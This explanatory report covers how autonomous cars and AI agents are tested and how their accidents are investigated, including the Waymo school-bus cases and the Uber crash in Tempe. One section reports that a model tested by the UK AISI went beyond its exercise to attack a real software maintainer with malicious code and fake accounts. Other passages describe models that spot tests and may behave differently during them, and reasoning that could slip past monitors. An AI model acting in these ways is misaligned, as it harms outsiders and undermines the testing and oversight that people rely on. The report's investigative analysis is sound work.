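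Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions that carry most of the risk, because random tests may rarely include them. Engineers can then weight the results by how common those conditions are. Suppose a car fails in 2% of simulated encounters with pedestrians on rainy nights, and these make up 0.1% of all encounters. Random testing would then produce one such failure in about 50,000 runs, while simulating only these encounters would produce one in about 50. However, the 0.1% has to come from data on real roads, and the calculation leaves out any danger that nobody thought to simulate.

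### AI models that recognize tests

Software, unlike a car's brakes, can detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone programming it to. The clues might include oddly tidy customer emails or a company that doesn't exist.

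AI models increasingly appear to recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, found that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. The model also cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. It may be just as honest in ordinary use, since a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. But the test result alone can't establish whether the model seldom cheats in general or only when it suspects a test.

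When an agent recognizes that it is being tested, the test no longer samples the behaviour that people want to predict. By the 3/*p* rule, 300 tests without a violation support the claim that an agent breaks its rules in fewer than 1% of tasks. But suppose the agent recognized 270 of those tests, and that this was enough to make it behave well in them. Only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, and they support the weaker claim that the rate is below 10%. Thousands more tests that the agent can recognize would make the estimate more precise, but no more accurate for ordinary use.

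Testers can't discard every test that a model recognizes, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it. An agent may also mistake a real task for a test and do something harmful because it assumes that no real person is affected.

Developers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by building the test from records of real work, with the typos and half-finished files left in. They can also check a sample of what the agent does in service. Sampling measures ordinary use directly, but it finds failures only after they have reached customers.

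## Why is it hard to establish the cause of an accident?

Investigators can often reconstruct what an autonomous system did before an accident, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. They have more trouble determining why testing missed the fault, whether a correction will last, and how much of the accident to attribute to the machine, the person supervising it or the company behind it. Two American cases are unusually well documented. In one, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. In the other, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

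### What an investigation has to deliver

A useful investigation establishes what happened, what caused it, and what changes would prevent a repeat. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines a probable cause, and recommends changes. It doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. It can't enforce its recommendations, but *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) notes that companies typically adopt them. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, investigates defects and can demand a recall.

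A cause here is anything without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less serious. Most accidents have several causes at once. For example, a delivery robot that ran over somebody's foot might not have done so if it had been slower, if its camera had been clean, if the depot had tested it on crowded pavements, or if the person had been looking.

### Accidents without a broken part

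An autonomous system can cause an accident while every part works as designed, so investigators may have no broken part, such as a snapped brake cable, to compare with an intact one and recommend strengthening. Suppose the delivery robot's vision software mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin. The prediction software assumes that bins stay where they are, and the planner leaves 20 centimetres of clearance around anything stationary. The child stands up and the robot hits her. Engineers could train the vision software on more crouching children, make the prediction software allow for mistaken labels, or widen the clearance. Any of these changes might have prevented the collision, so which part of the system investigators call faulty is partly a matter of choice.

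If the vision software is a neural network, the engineers can show that it misclassified this image, but they may not be able to give a useful explanation of why. Retraining it on more pictures of children would probably reduce such mistakes, but it might also change how the network classifies other things, such as dogs.

A snapped cable can still be examined after an accident, but a company may replace the software on its whole fleet before an investigator asks to see it. The company also holds most of the evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo during the school bus inquiry, shows how much an outside investigator has to ask for. The agency requested the software version in each car at the time of each incident and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also requested video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation,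 the paths the car had planned, and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo had to explain briefly the decision-making behind each incident and provide extra data wherever the video didn't fully account for the car's behaviour.

NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, up to a maximum of about $139 million. It can compel answers this way, but it still depends on the company's engineers to interpret their own system.

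The public usually sees less than the regulator. Tesla had asked NHTSA to black out parts of its crash reports as confidential business information. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the uncensored versions suggest that a remote operator was driving in at least two crashes. In one of them, the operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. Someone who had only the censored reports could easily have blamed the software for these crashes.

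### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove round the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of that incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

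Waymo gave its own explanation on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that manufacturers file when they recall a product. The cars had long included features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and so moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

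The fault came from combining the older feature with the new prediction method. The older feature had not produced this behaviour before August, and the new method alone would presumably have done little harm around school buses. An engineer who reviewed either one separately might reasonably have approved it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee ordered a correction outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus. On 2 December, a second committee, which had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses, decided on a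 recall.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since all had run the same software. Waymo owned all the vehicles and had already updated them, so none had to be brought in. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and said it had caused no collisions.

This technical explanation is quite good because it identifies the release that triggered the problem, the older feature involved and why the trouble began when it did. But it may not cover all of the incidents. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district knew of 20 citations by 1 December, eight more than Waymo had linked to the fault across all its cities. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The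 Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any of these cases that happened before it. Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but some of the incidents probably had another cause.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

An incident in Austin certainly involved something else. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo with nobody aboard on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

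The Waymo's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus since the Waymo stopped, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed it past, making six in all, including the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The November correction applies to buses that the software recognizes as loading or unloading, so it would not have helped if the software couldn't detect whether the signals were active. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo and the school district met in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' various light patterns, so the company may already have been working on how its cars recognized those patterns.

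It is clear what the agent got wrong, but not why. The video may have been poor, the agent may have misread the question, or the training may have been at fault. It is also unclear why the software needed help with strobing lights in daylight, and why one mistaken word was enough to override whatever signs had made the car stop. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the agency expected in January that the investigation would take 12 to 14 months. That would put the final report in early 2027, when the cars will probably be running different software.

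### Whether the correction worked

By late January, Waymo's cars had committed about two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the November update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after the date Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

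The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the correction doesn't show that the correction had no effect. Suppose the agency's list held 10 incidents from the two months before 17 November and 12 from the four months after it. Most would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 3. The fleet was also driving more miles in 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. To judge the remedy, we would need to know how many incidents there were and how often the cars met a stopped bus. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has marked the total number of incidents confidential, and points out that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

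Waymo's claim about citations needs similar care, because schools close in the summer and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first known case didn't. But if Austin alone had continued to issue two citations a month, there would have been about ten in the school months between the end of March and early November, and the chance of none would be far below one in a thousand. If the claim is right, and the bus cameras and police were as active as before, something did improve, probably because of a change made after January rather than the November correction. NHTSA could therefore find the original remedy inadequate even if the cars now behave well around school buses.

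People can sometimes prevent an accident from recurring without knowing its cause. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the company disagreed. Waymo did restrict freeway driving before its engineers had found the root cause of 13 incidents in freeway construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Such restrictions are effective but expensive, and the original risk returns if a company lifts them without having found the cause.

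### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months later.

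Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the software had reported no sensor failure. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was nearly 110 metres away. Even moderate braking would have stopped it in about 65 metres. Uber gave the investigators its recorded data and a playback, from which they worked out how the software had classified her:

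| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
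| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. When it briefly classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it treated her as travelling along the lane like other traffic. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

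The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. They had also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If braking within those limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

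Removing the delay, which seems the obvious cause, would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that began to slow at once, but within Uber's braking limits, would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. If Uber had allowed full braking, the car would have lost most of its speed. If the software had kept its record of the woman's movements each time it relabeled her, the emergency would probably not have arisen.

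The Volvo also came with its own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

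The employee in the driver's seat looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that showed the software's status. But the car's video showed her putting a phone by the console before the trip, her phone records showed it was streaming a television programme, and the tablet's log recorded no use in the last 19 minutes. Without these records, the investigators might have concluded that Uber's tablet had distracted her.

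The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation tends to produce. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed video of them at work, though it could. The board also listed as contributing factors Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have impaired.

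### Why testing missed the faults

In both inquiries, engineers could explain the machine's behavior by identifying which rules had interacted badly and when. Both companies' software had separate stages for recognizing objects, predicting their movement and planning a response, which helped investigators see which stage had gone wrong. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering would have left much less to examine.

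It is harder to explain why nobody caught the faults beforehand. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, but few people walked there. Investigators counted 66 pedestrians in a day, probably more than usual because of a nearby musical event, and the road had no record of pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. Uber's cars could therefore complete thousands of trips without anyone crossing in front of them at night. Uber could still have foreseen the danger, since it is well known that people cross roads away from crosswalks. The NTSB treats the software's limitations as a risk that Uber had anticipated and failed to manage.

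Waymo's fault was less obvious because it depended on how a new prediction method interacted with older behaviour meant as a courtesy to buses. Waymo doesn't explain in its recall report why its checks before the August release missed the fault. The tests may have confirmed that the car stopped for a bus but not run long enough to confirm that it stayed stopped. Or the simulated buses may not have behaved in the way that caused the software to register the car as blocking them. These explanations call for different changes to Waymo's testing, so knowing how the software failed isn't enough to determine how to catch similar faults in future.

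### "It would have stopped"

A claim about what caused an accident is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and in these cases most claims about what would have happened came from the companies. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its replacement software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14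 mph.

Investigators need estimates like these, which may well be right. But each came from a company with an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation without the software or the model. A successful replay also shows only that the new software handles one crash its engineers already know about, and the software might still fail if the pedestrian were pushing a pram.

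The NTSB's six recommendations after the Tempe crash called for safety assessments and application reviews before companies could test on public roads, and for Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None concerned how a car should recognize pedestrians. This was probably sensible, because Uber had already replaced the faulty software, and a recommendation about bicycles and lost tracking histories would not have helped a company whose software failed in a different way.

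### Dividing the cause

An investigation can establish that several factors contributed to a crash but not how much each contributed. If the employee in Tempe had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same is probably true if the software had kept its tracking history, or if the Volvo's automatic braking had been enabled. If changing any one of these three factors would have prevented the death, then each accounts for 100% of it in that sense. The shares add up to 300%, and more data about the crash wouldn't reduce that total.

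The NTSB nevertheless put the employee's distraction first and the company's failings second. Others could reasonably reverse the order, because the board describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber could have expected such distraction from any operator left alone to watch a machine that nearly always drove well. To prevent another death, it makes sense to start with what people can change most reliably. Leaving a car's emergency brakes switched on is easier than keeping someone alert through dozens of loops of the same route.

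The cause of the incident in Austin on 12 January is similarly hard to establish. The car would presumably have waited if the agent in Michigan had answered "Yes". It would also have waited if Waymo had designed it to stay put whenever its cameras detected an extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and Waymo's chief safety officer has noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But each of those drivers controlled only one car, whereas Waymo's whole fleet uses the same method of consulting remote staff.

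## What records and methods help investigators explain a machine's decision?

To explain a decision, investigators need a record of what the machine detected and how it selected its action. Suppose a delivery robot swerves round a parked van and hits a cyclist. Street cameras would show the swerve, but not whether the robot had detected the cyclist or evaluated stopping as an option. Investigators also need a way to test what would have happened under different conditions.

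### What a record must hold

The record should start with the raw sensor data, which is the best evidence of what the robot could have detected. It should also include the software's internal estimates, such as "cyclist, 60% likely, moving at 4 m/s", because the robot acts on those rather than directly on the raw data.

Records of the options the robot rejected are also useful. If the planner gave swerving a penalty of 4.1 and stopping a penalty of 4.3, a slightly different estimate would have made the robot stop. If the penalties were 4 and 40, a small change would not have altered the decision, and engineers should look for a larger error.

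The record has to identify the exact software version, including the numbers that any neural network learned in training. Waymo could explain its school bus violations partly because it knew when each release had reached its cars.

All the robot's parts also need a common clock. Suppose the robot brakes 0.2 seconds after a cyclist appears, but the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of the motor controller's. The log would show the robot braking 0.1 seconds before the cyclist appeared, and investigators might waste days looking for another obstacle that never existed.

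### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for the recorder, which can be a device or software. It securely stores the sensor data, movements and control decisions of a social robot (one that interacts with people) so that investigators can use them after an accident or near miss.

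*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains why the recorder should store reasoning as well as movements. It argues that an investigator could discover exactly why a robot made the wrong decision by examining a record of its "ethical governor", the component that handles its ethical reasoning. The record would contain the component's internal states just before the accident. This is plausible if the component applies explicit rules, because the log might show that a rule about wheelchairs was never triggered. It is much less plausible for a neural network, whose internal states are only long lists of numbers.

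A log also leaves out much of what the people involved were doing. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a robotic frame worn on the upper body. Volunteers played the wearer and the witnesses. Other volunteers interviewed them all and used their accounts and the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

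The exercise showed how investigators can combine data with witness accounts. The data might show when the frame's arm moved, but only the wearer could say that she had been reaching for a falling cup. Staging an accident also lets the organizers compare the investigators' conclusions with the script. However, volunteers have no job or licence to lose, so they may be franker than witnesses to a real accident.

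### Replay

If the software is deterministic, engineers can reproduce the decision by running the same version on the recorded inputs. They can then change one thing at a time. For example, if a robot no longer swerves once they correct its estimate of a cyclist's speed, the error in that estimate helped cause the swerve.

A recording is useful only until the software acts differently than it did in the original run. If a corrected planner stops the robot behind the van, the rest of the video no longer matches what the robot would see, because it was filmed from a robot that kept moving. Engineers then need a simulator to generate what the sensors would have detected.

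*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones by restarting a simulated drive just before the crash with a modified planner. The restart goes back only by the car's minimum reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and simulation steps of 0.1 seconds, that is three steps before the crash. Starting much earlier could produce a completely different drive, but this short window will miss earlier mistakes, such as approaching a junction too fast.

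Replay is less conclusive for a system that involves chance, such as most AI agents. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's booking, and its owner restarts it 100 times from the moment before the deletion. If it deletes the booking in 30 runs, the owner learns that the risk was about 30%, but not why the agent deleted it the first time. Even if the owner had saved every random choice and could repeat the original run exactly, attributing the deletion to chance would explain little.

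Comparing rates is more informative. Suppose the owner removes one ambiguous sentence from the agent's instructions, and the agent then deletes the booking in 2 runs out of 100. At most 2 of the 30 deletions would have happened without the sentence, so it made the difference in at least 28. Ignoring sampling error, the chance that it made the difference in the original run is at least 28/30, or about 93%. That is enough for most practical purposes, including deciding to rewrite the sentence.

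### Replaying an AI agent's attack

The UK's AISI used replay to investigate an incident from its own tests in July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

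The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so the obvious explanation is that it mistook real people for fictional ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others they asked the model whether continuing was allowed and whether it would harm a real person.

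With about four edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

If mistaken identity had caused the attack, evidence of the maintainer's real identity should have made attacks rarer. That evidence didn't reduce attacks, but a direct prohibition did. However, the edits to the evidence may not have changed the model's conclusion, since in at least some runs it still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated.

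Järviniemi and colleagues think the models' conclusion that the maintainer was simulated is suspect. They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave, all of which favoured that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Honest mistakes would probably have supported each view some of the time, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They can't say what in its training produced this tendency because they don't have enough information about that training.

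The behaviour occurred in other situations too. In 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six models exceeded 8%. The later Anthropic models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, but these are hard to interpret because those models also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested.

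Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. These rates also depend on where the replay starts. A replay from just before the attack measures whether the model will carry out a plan, but reveals little about how often it would have formed that plan from scratch.

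The company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. But Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident at Anthropic in which one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

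### Actual causality

Replay produces a list of changes that would have altered the outcome, but investigators still have to decide which of them count as causes. The simplest method is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when another event was enough to produce the same outcome. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, give the standard example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, when one match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if only one match had been dropped, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire.

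The theory of *actual causality* avoids this result by allowing the investigator to change other conditions first. Write *A* and *B* for the two matches and *F* for the fire, with 1 meaning that something happened and 0 that it didn't:

$$F = \max(A, B)$$

In the actual case, *A* and *B* are both 1. Setting only *A* to 0 leaves *F* at 1. But if the investigator first sets *B* to 0, *F* depends entirely on *A*, so the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

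An event's *degree of responsibility* is 1 divided by the smallest number of changes, including a change to that event, needed to prevent the outcome. Preventing the fire takes two changes, so each match has a responsibility of 1/2. If the fire had needed both matches, removing either would have prevented it, so each would have a responsibility of 1. As with the causes of the Tempe crash, these numbers are not shares of a fixed total.

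The theory restricts which conditions an investigator may change. In one example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The investigator may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause, unlike Billy's.

### Finding the obstacles behind a crash

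Elimelech and colleagues applied this theory to a simulated car. A neural network uses a laser scanner to steer the car along a track with round obstacles. To find the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces a crash, their program removes some of them, reruns the drive and checks whether the same crash happens.

The method has two rules to prevent misleading answers. An explanation can't include an obstacle that the scanner never detected, such as one beyond the crash site. The rerun also has to end in the same kind of crash, which here means hitting the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashed after the program removed an obstacle, but in a different place, so the remaining obstacles didn't explain the original crash.

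Trying every combination doubles the number of simulations with each obstacle the car detected, so 10 obstacles require 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A faster version first removes obstacles at random in 200 runs and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. Starting with the most responsible, it adds obstacles one by one until the crash recurs, then tries every combination of the obstacles it added. If the crash recurs after seven obstacles, the total is 200 + 7 + 2⁷ = 335 runs.

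The researchers tested both versions on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The medians were:

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the smallest explanation | Runs when trying everything | Runs with the faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster version found the smallest possible explanation in every case. Its 200 preliminary runs are unnecessary on simple tracks, but with 15 obstacles it needs about a third as many runs. Skipping the last step cuts the total to just over 200 runs at every track size, but the explanations then contain 5 to 7.5 obstacles, which makes them far less helpful to an engineer.

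Knowing a set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash helps engineers recreate it, but knowing the smallest change that avoids the crash is more useful for preventing it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds explanations that identify this change. With a limit of 400 runs, its method found safe scenarios closer to the original crash than two competing methods did in almost every setting.

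Both methods look for causes in the car's surroundings, but the cause can also be one of the machine's own choices. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) traces a simulated F-16's failure to reach the required altitude in time to the autopilot's decision to lower the nose. None of these methods explains why a neural network steers badly near a particular pair of obstacles. They also need a simulator, and deleting a circle from a track is much easier than working out how a real street would have looked without the van.

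### Asking the machine

Asking a machine why it acted is quick, but the process that produces its explanation may be separate from the one that produced the action. Suppose an engineer programs a delivery robot to display "obstacle ahead" whenever it stops. If the robot stops because its battery is low, the display will be wrong without any malfunction or intent to deceive.

When someone asks a language model agent why it issued a refund, the model generates a plausible answer from the text available to it, which usually includes a log of its actions. An outsider who read the same log could write much the same answer. This process doesn't guarantee that the answer matches the calculations that led to the refund.

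The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it becomes part of the input for the model's next step. But it can omit factors that affected the decision. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in AISI's replays contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When the researchers asked them directly, the same models consistently answered that an attack would cause harm, so an investigator who had only those answers would have expected them not to attack.

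A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis to test. If an agent's explanation for a refund is that the airline cancelled the flight, its owner can rerun the task with the flight on time. If the agent still issues the refund, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Järviniemi and colleagues used much the same method to test the claim that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which they had no clear way to verify, but say they could not have understood the incident without it.

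### Incident data for AI agents

Records matter even more for an AI agent, which has no physical parts such as brakes to examine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing incident reports are not enough to explain what went wrong. They want investigators to have an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it uses. They also recommend what information developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep and hand over on request.

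Suppose a depot's AI agent refunds the wrong customer. The activity log shows that it searched for "Patel" and refunded the first result. The search tool's documentation shows that it lists the newest bookings first, which nobody had told the agent. The system's instructions include "resolve complaints quickly". If the depot has access to the system, it can test whether deleting that line makes the agent check the address. Without the tool's documentation, the depot would probably have blamed the model.

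Collecting such data doesn't prevent accidents unless somebody analyses it, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. In one experiment it cites, researchers used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This could produce a list of possible causes quickly, but if a report doesn't mention the search tool, the list probably won't either.

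Developers now disclose more than they used to, at least after serious incidents. For the Mythos 5 investigation, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, including the model's full reasoning. After separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and is voluntary, so a company with more to hide could give investigators less access.

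Someone also has to read the transcripts, which may run to thousands of steps for a long task. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Whether machines are easier to investigate than people

Machines are in some ways easier to investigate than people. They can record what they detected and did as it happens, while people forget and sometimes lie to protect themselves. In the Tempe case, phone records contradicted the operator's account. Investigators can also put a machine back in the same situation with the same information, change one fact, and repeat the test, which they can't do with a human driver. AISI did essentially this with Mythos 5, repeating the test 24 times.

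*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) proposes querying a car's decision program after a crash, much as a lawyer questions a witness. In one example, a pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from the car by a turning truck. A roadside computer misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late for the car to stop. An investigator could query the program to find out what it would have done if the warning had been correct, whereas a human driver could only guess at the answer to the same question.

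This advantage depends on the company having kept the inputs and the exact software, and on investigators being able to run that software. It is greatest for a deterministic program with a good simulator, and smaller for systems that include people. In the Austin school bus incident, Waymo might be able to rerun the car's software, but it can't rerun the decision of the remote agent who answered "No".

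The machine also has to behave in the replay as it did in the original event, and a model that recognizes tests may not. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the Mythos 5 incident because it recognized simulations too readily for them to trust the results. In 89% of runs on the 100 invented scenarios, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

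## Does full autonomy inevitably move decisions from people to machines?

Deploying a fully autonomous system does move some decisions from people to the machine, but this follows almost entirely from what "fully autonomous" means. Whether people also lose control is a separate question. The argument has three steps:

1. Within its task, a fully autonomous system chooses among alternatives without a person approving its choices or standing by to take over.
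2. People used to make those choices, or would have made them if the machine did not exist.
3. Deploying the system therefore moves those choices from people to the machine.

The first step only states the definition. The second is nearly as hard to dispute, since the University of York group already defines autonomy in terms of decisions that people might otherwise have made. Critics therefore mostly disagree about what counts as a decision and whether control moves to the machine along with it.

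### What counts as a decision

Whether full autonomy moves decisions from people to machines depends on what counts as a decision. If every choice counts, a delivery robot takes over thousands of decisions a day, but most are about things like which side of a lamp-post to pass, and hardly anyone would mind. Under a stricter definition, only a being that understands its reasons can decide, so no decision ever moves to a machine. Even then, a person has stopped making a decision, and a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has the same interest in whether it brakes under either definition.

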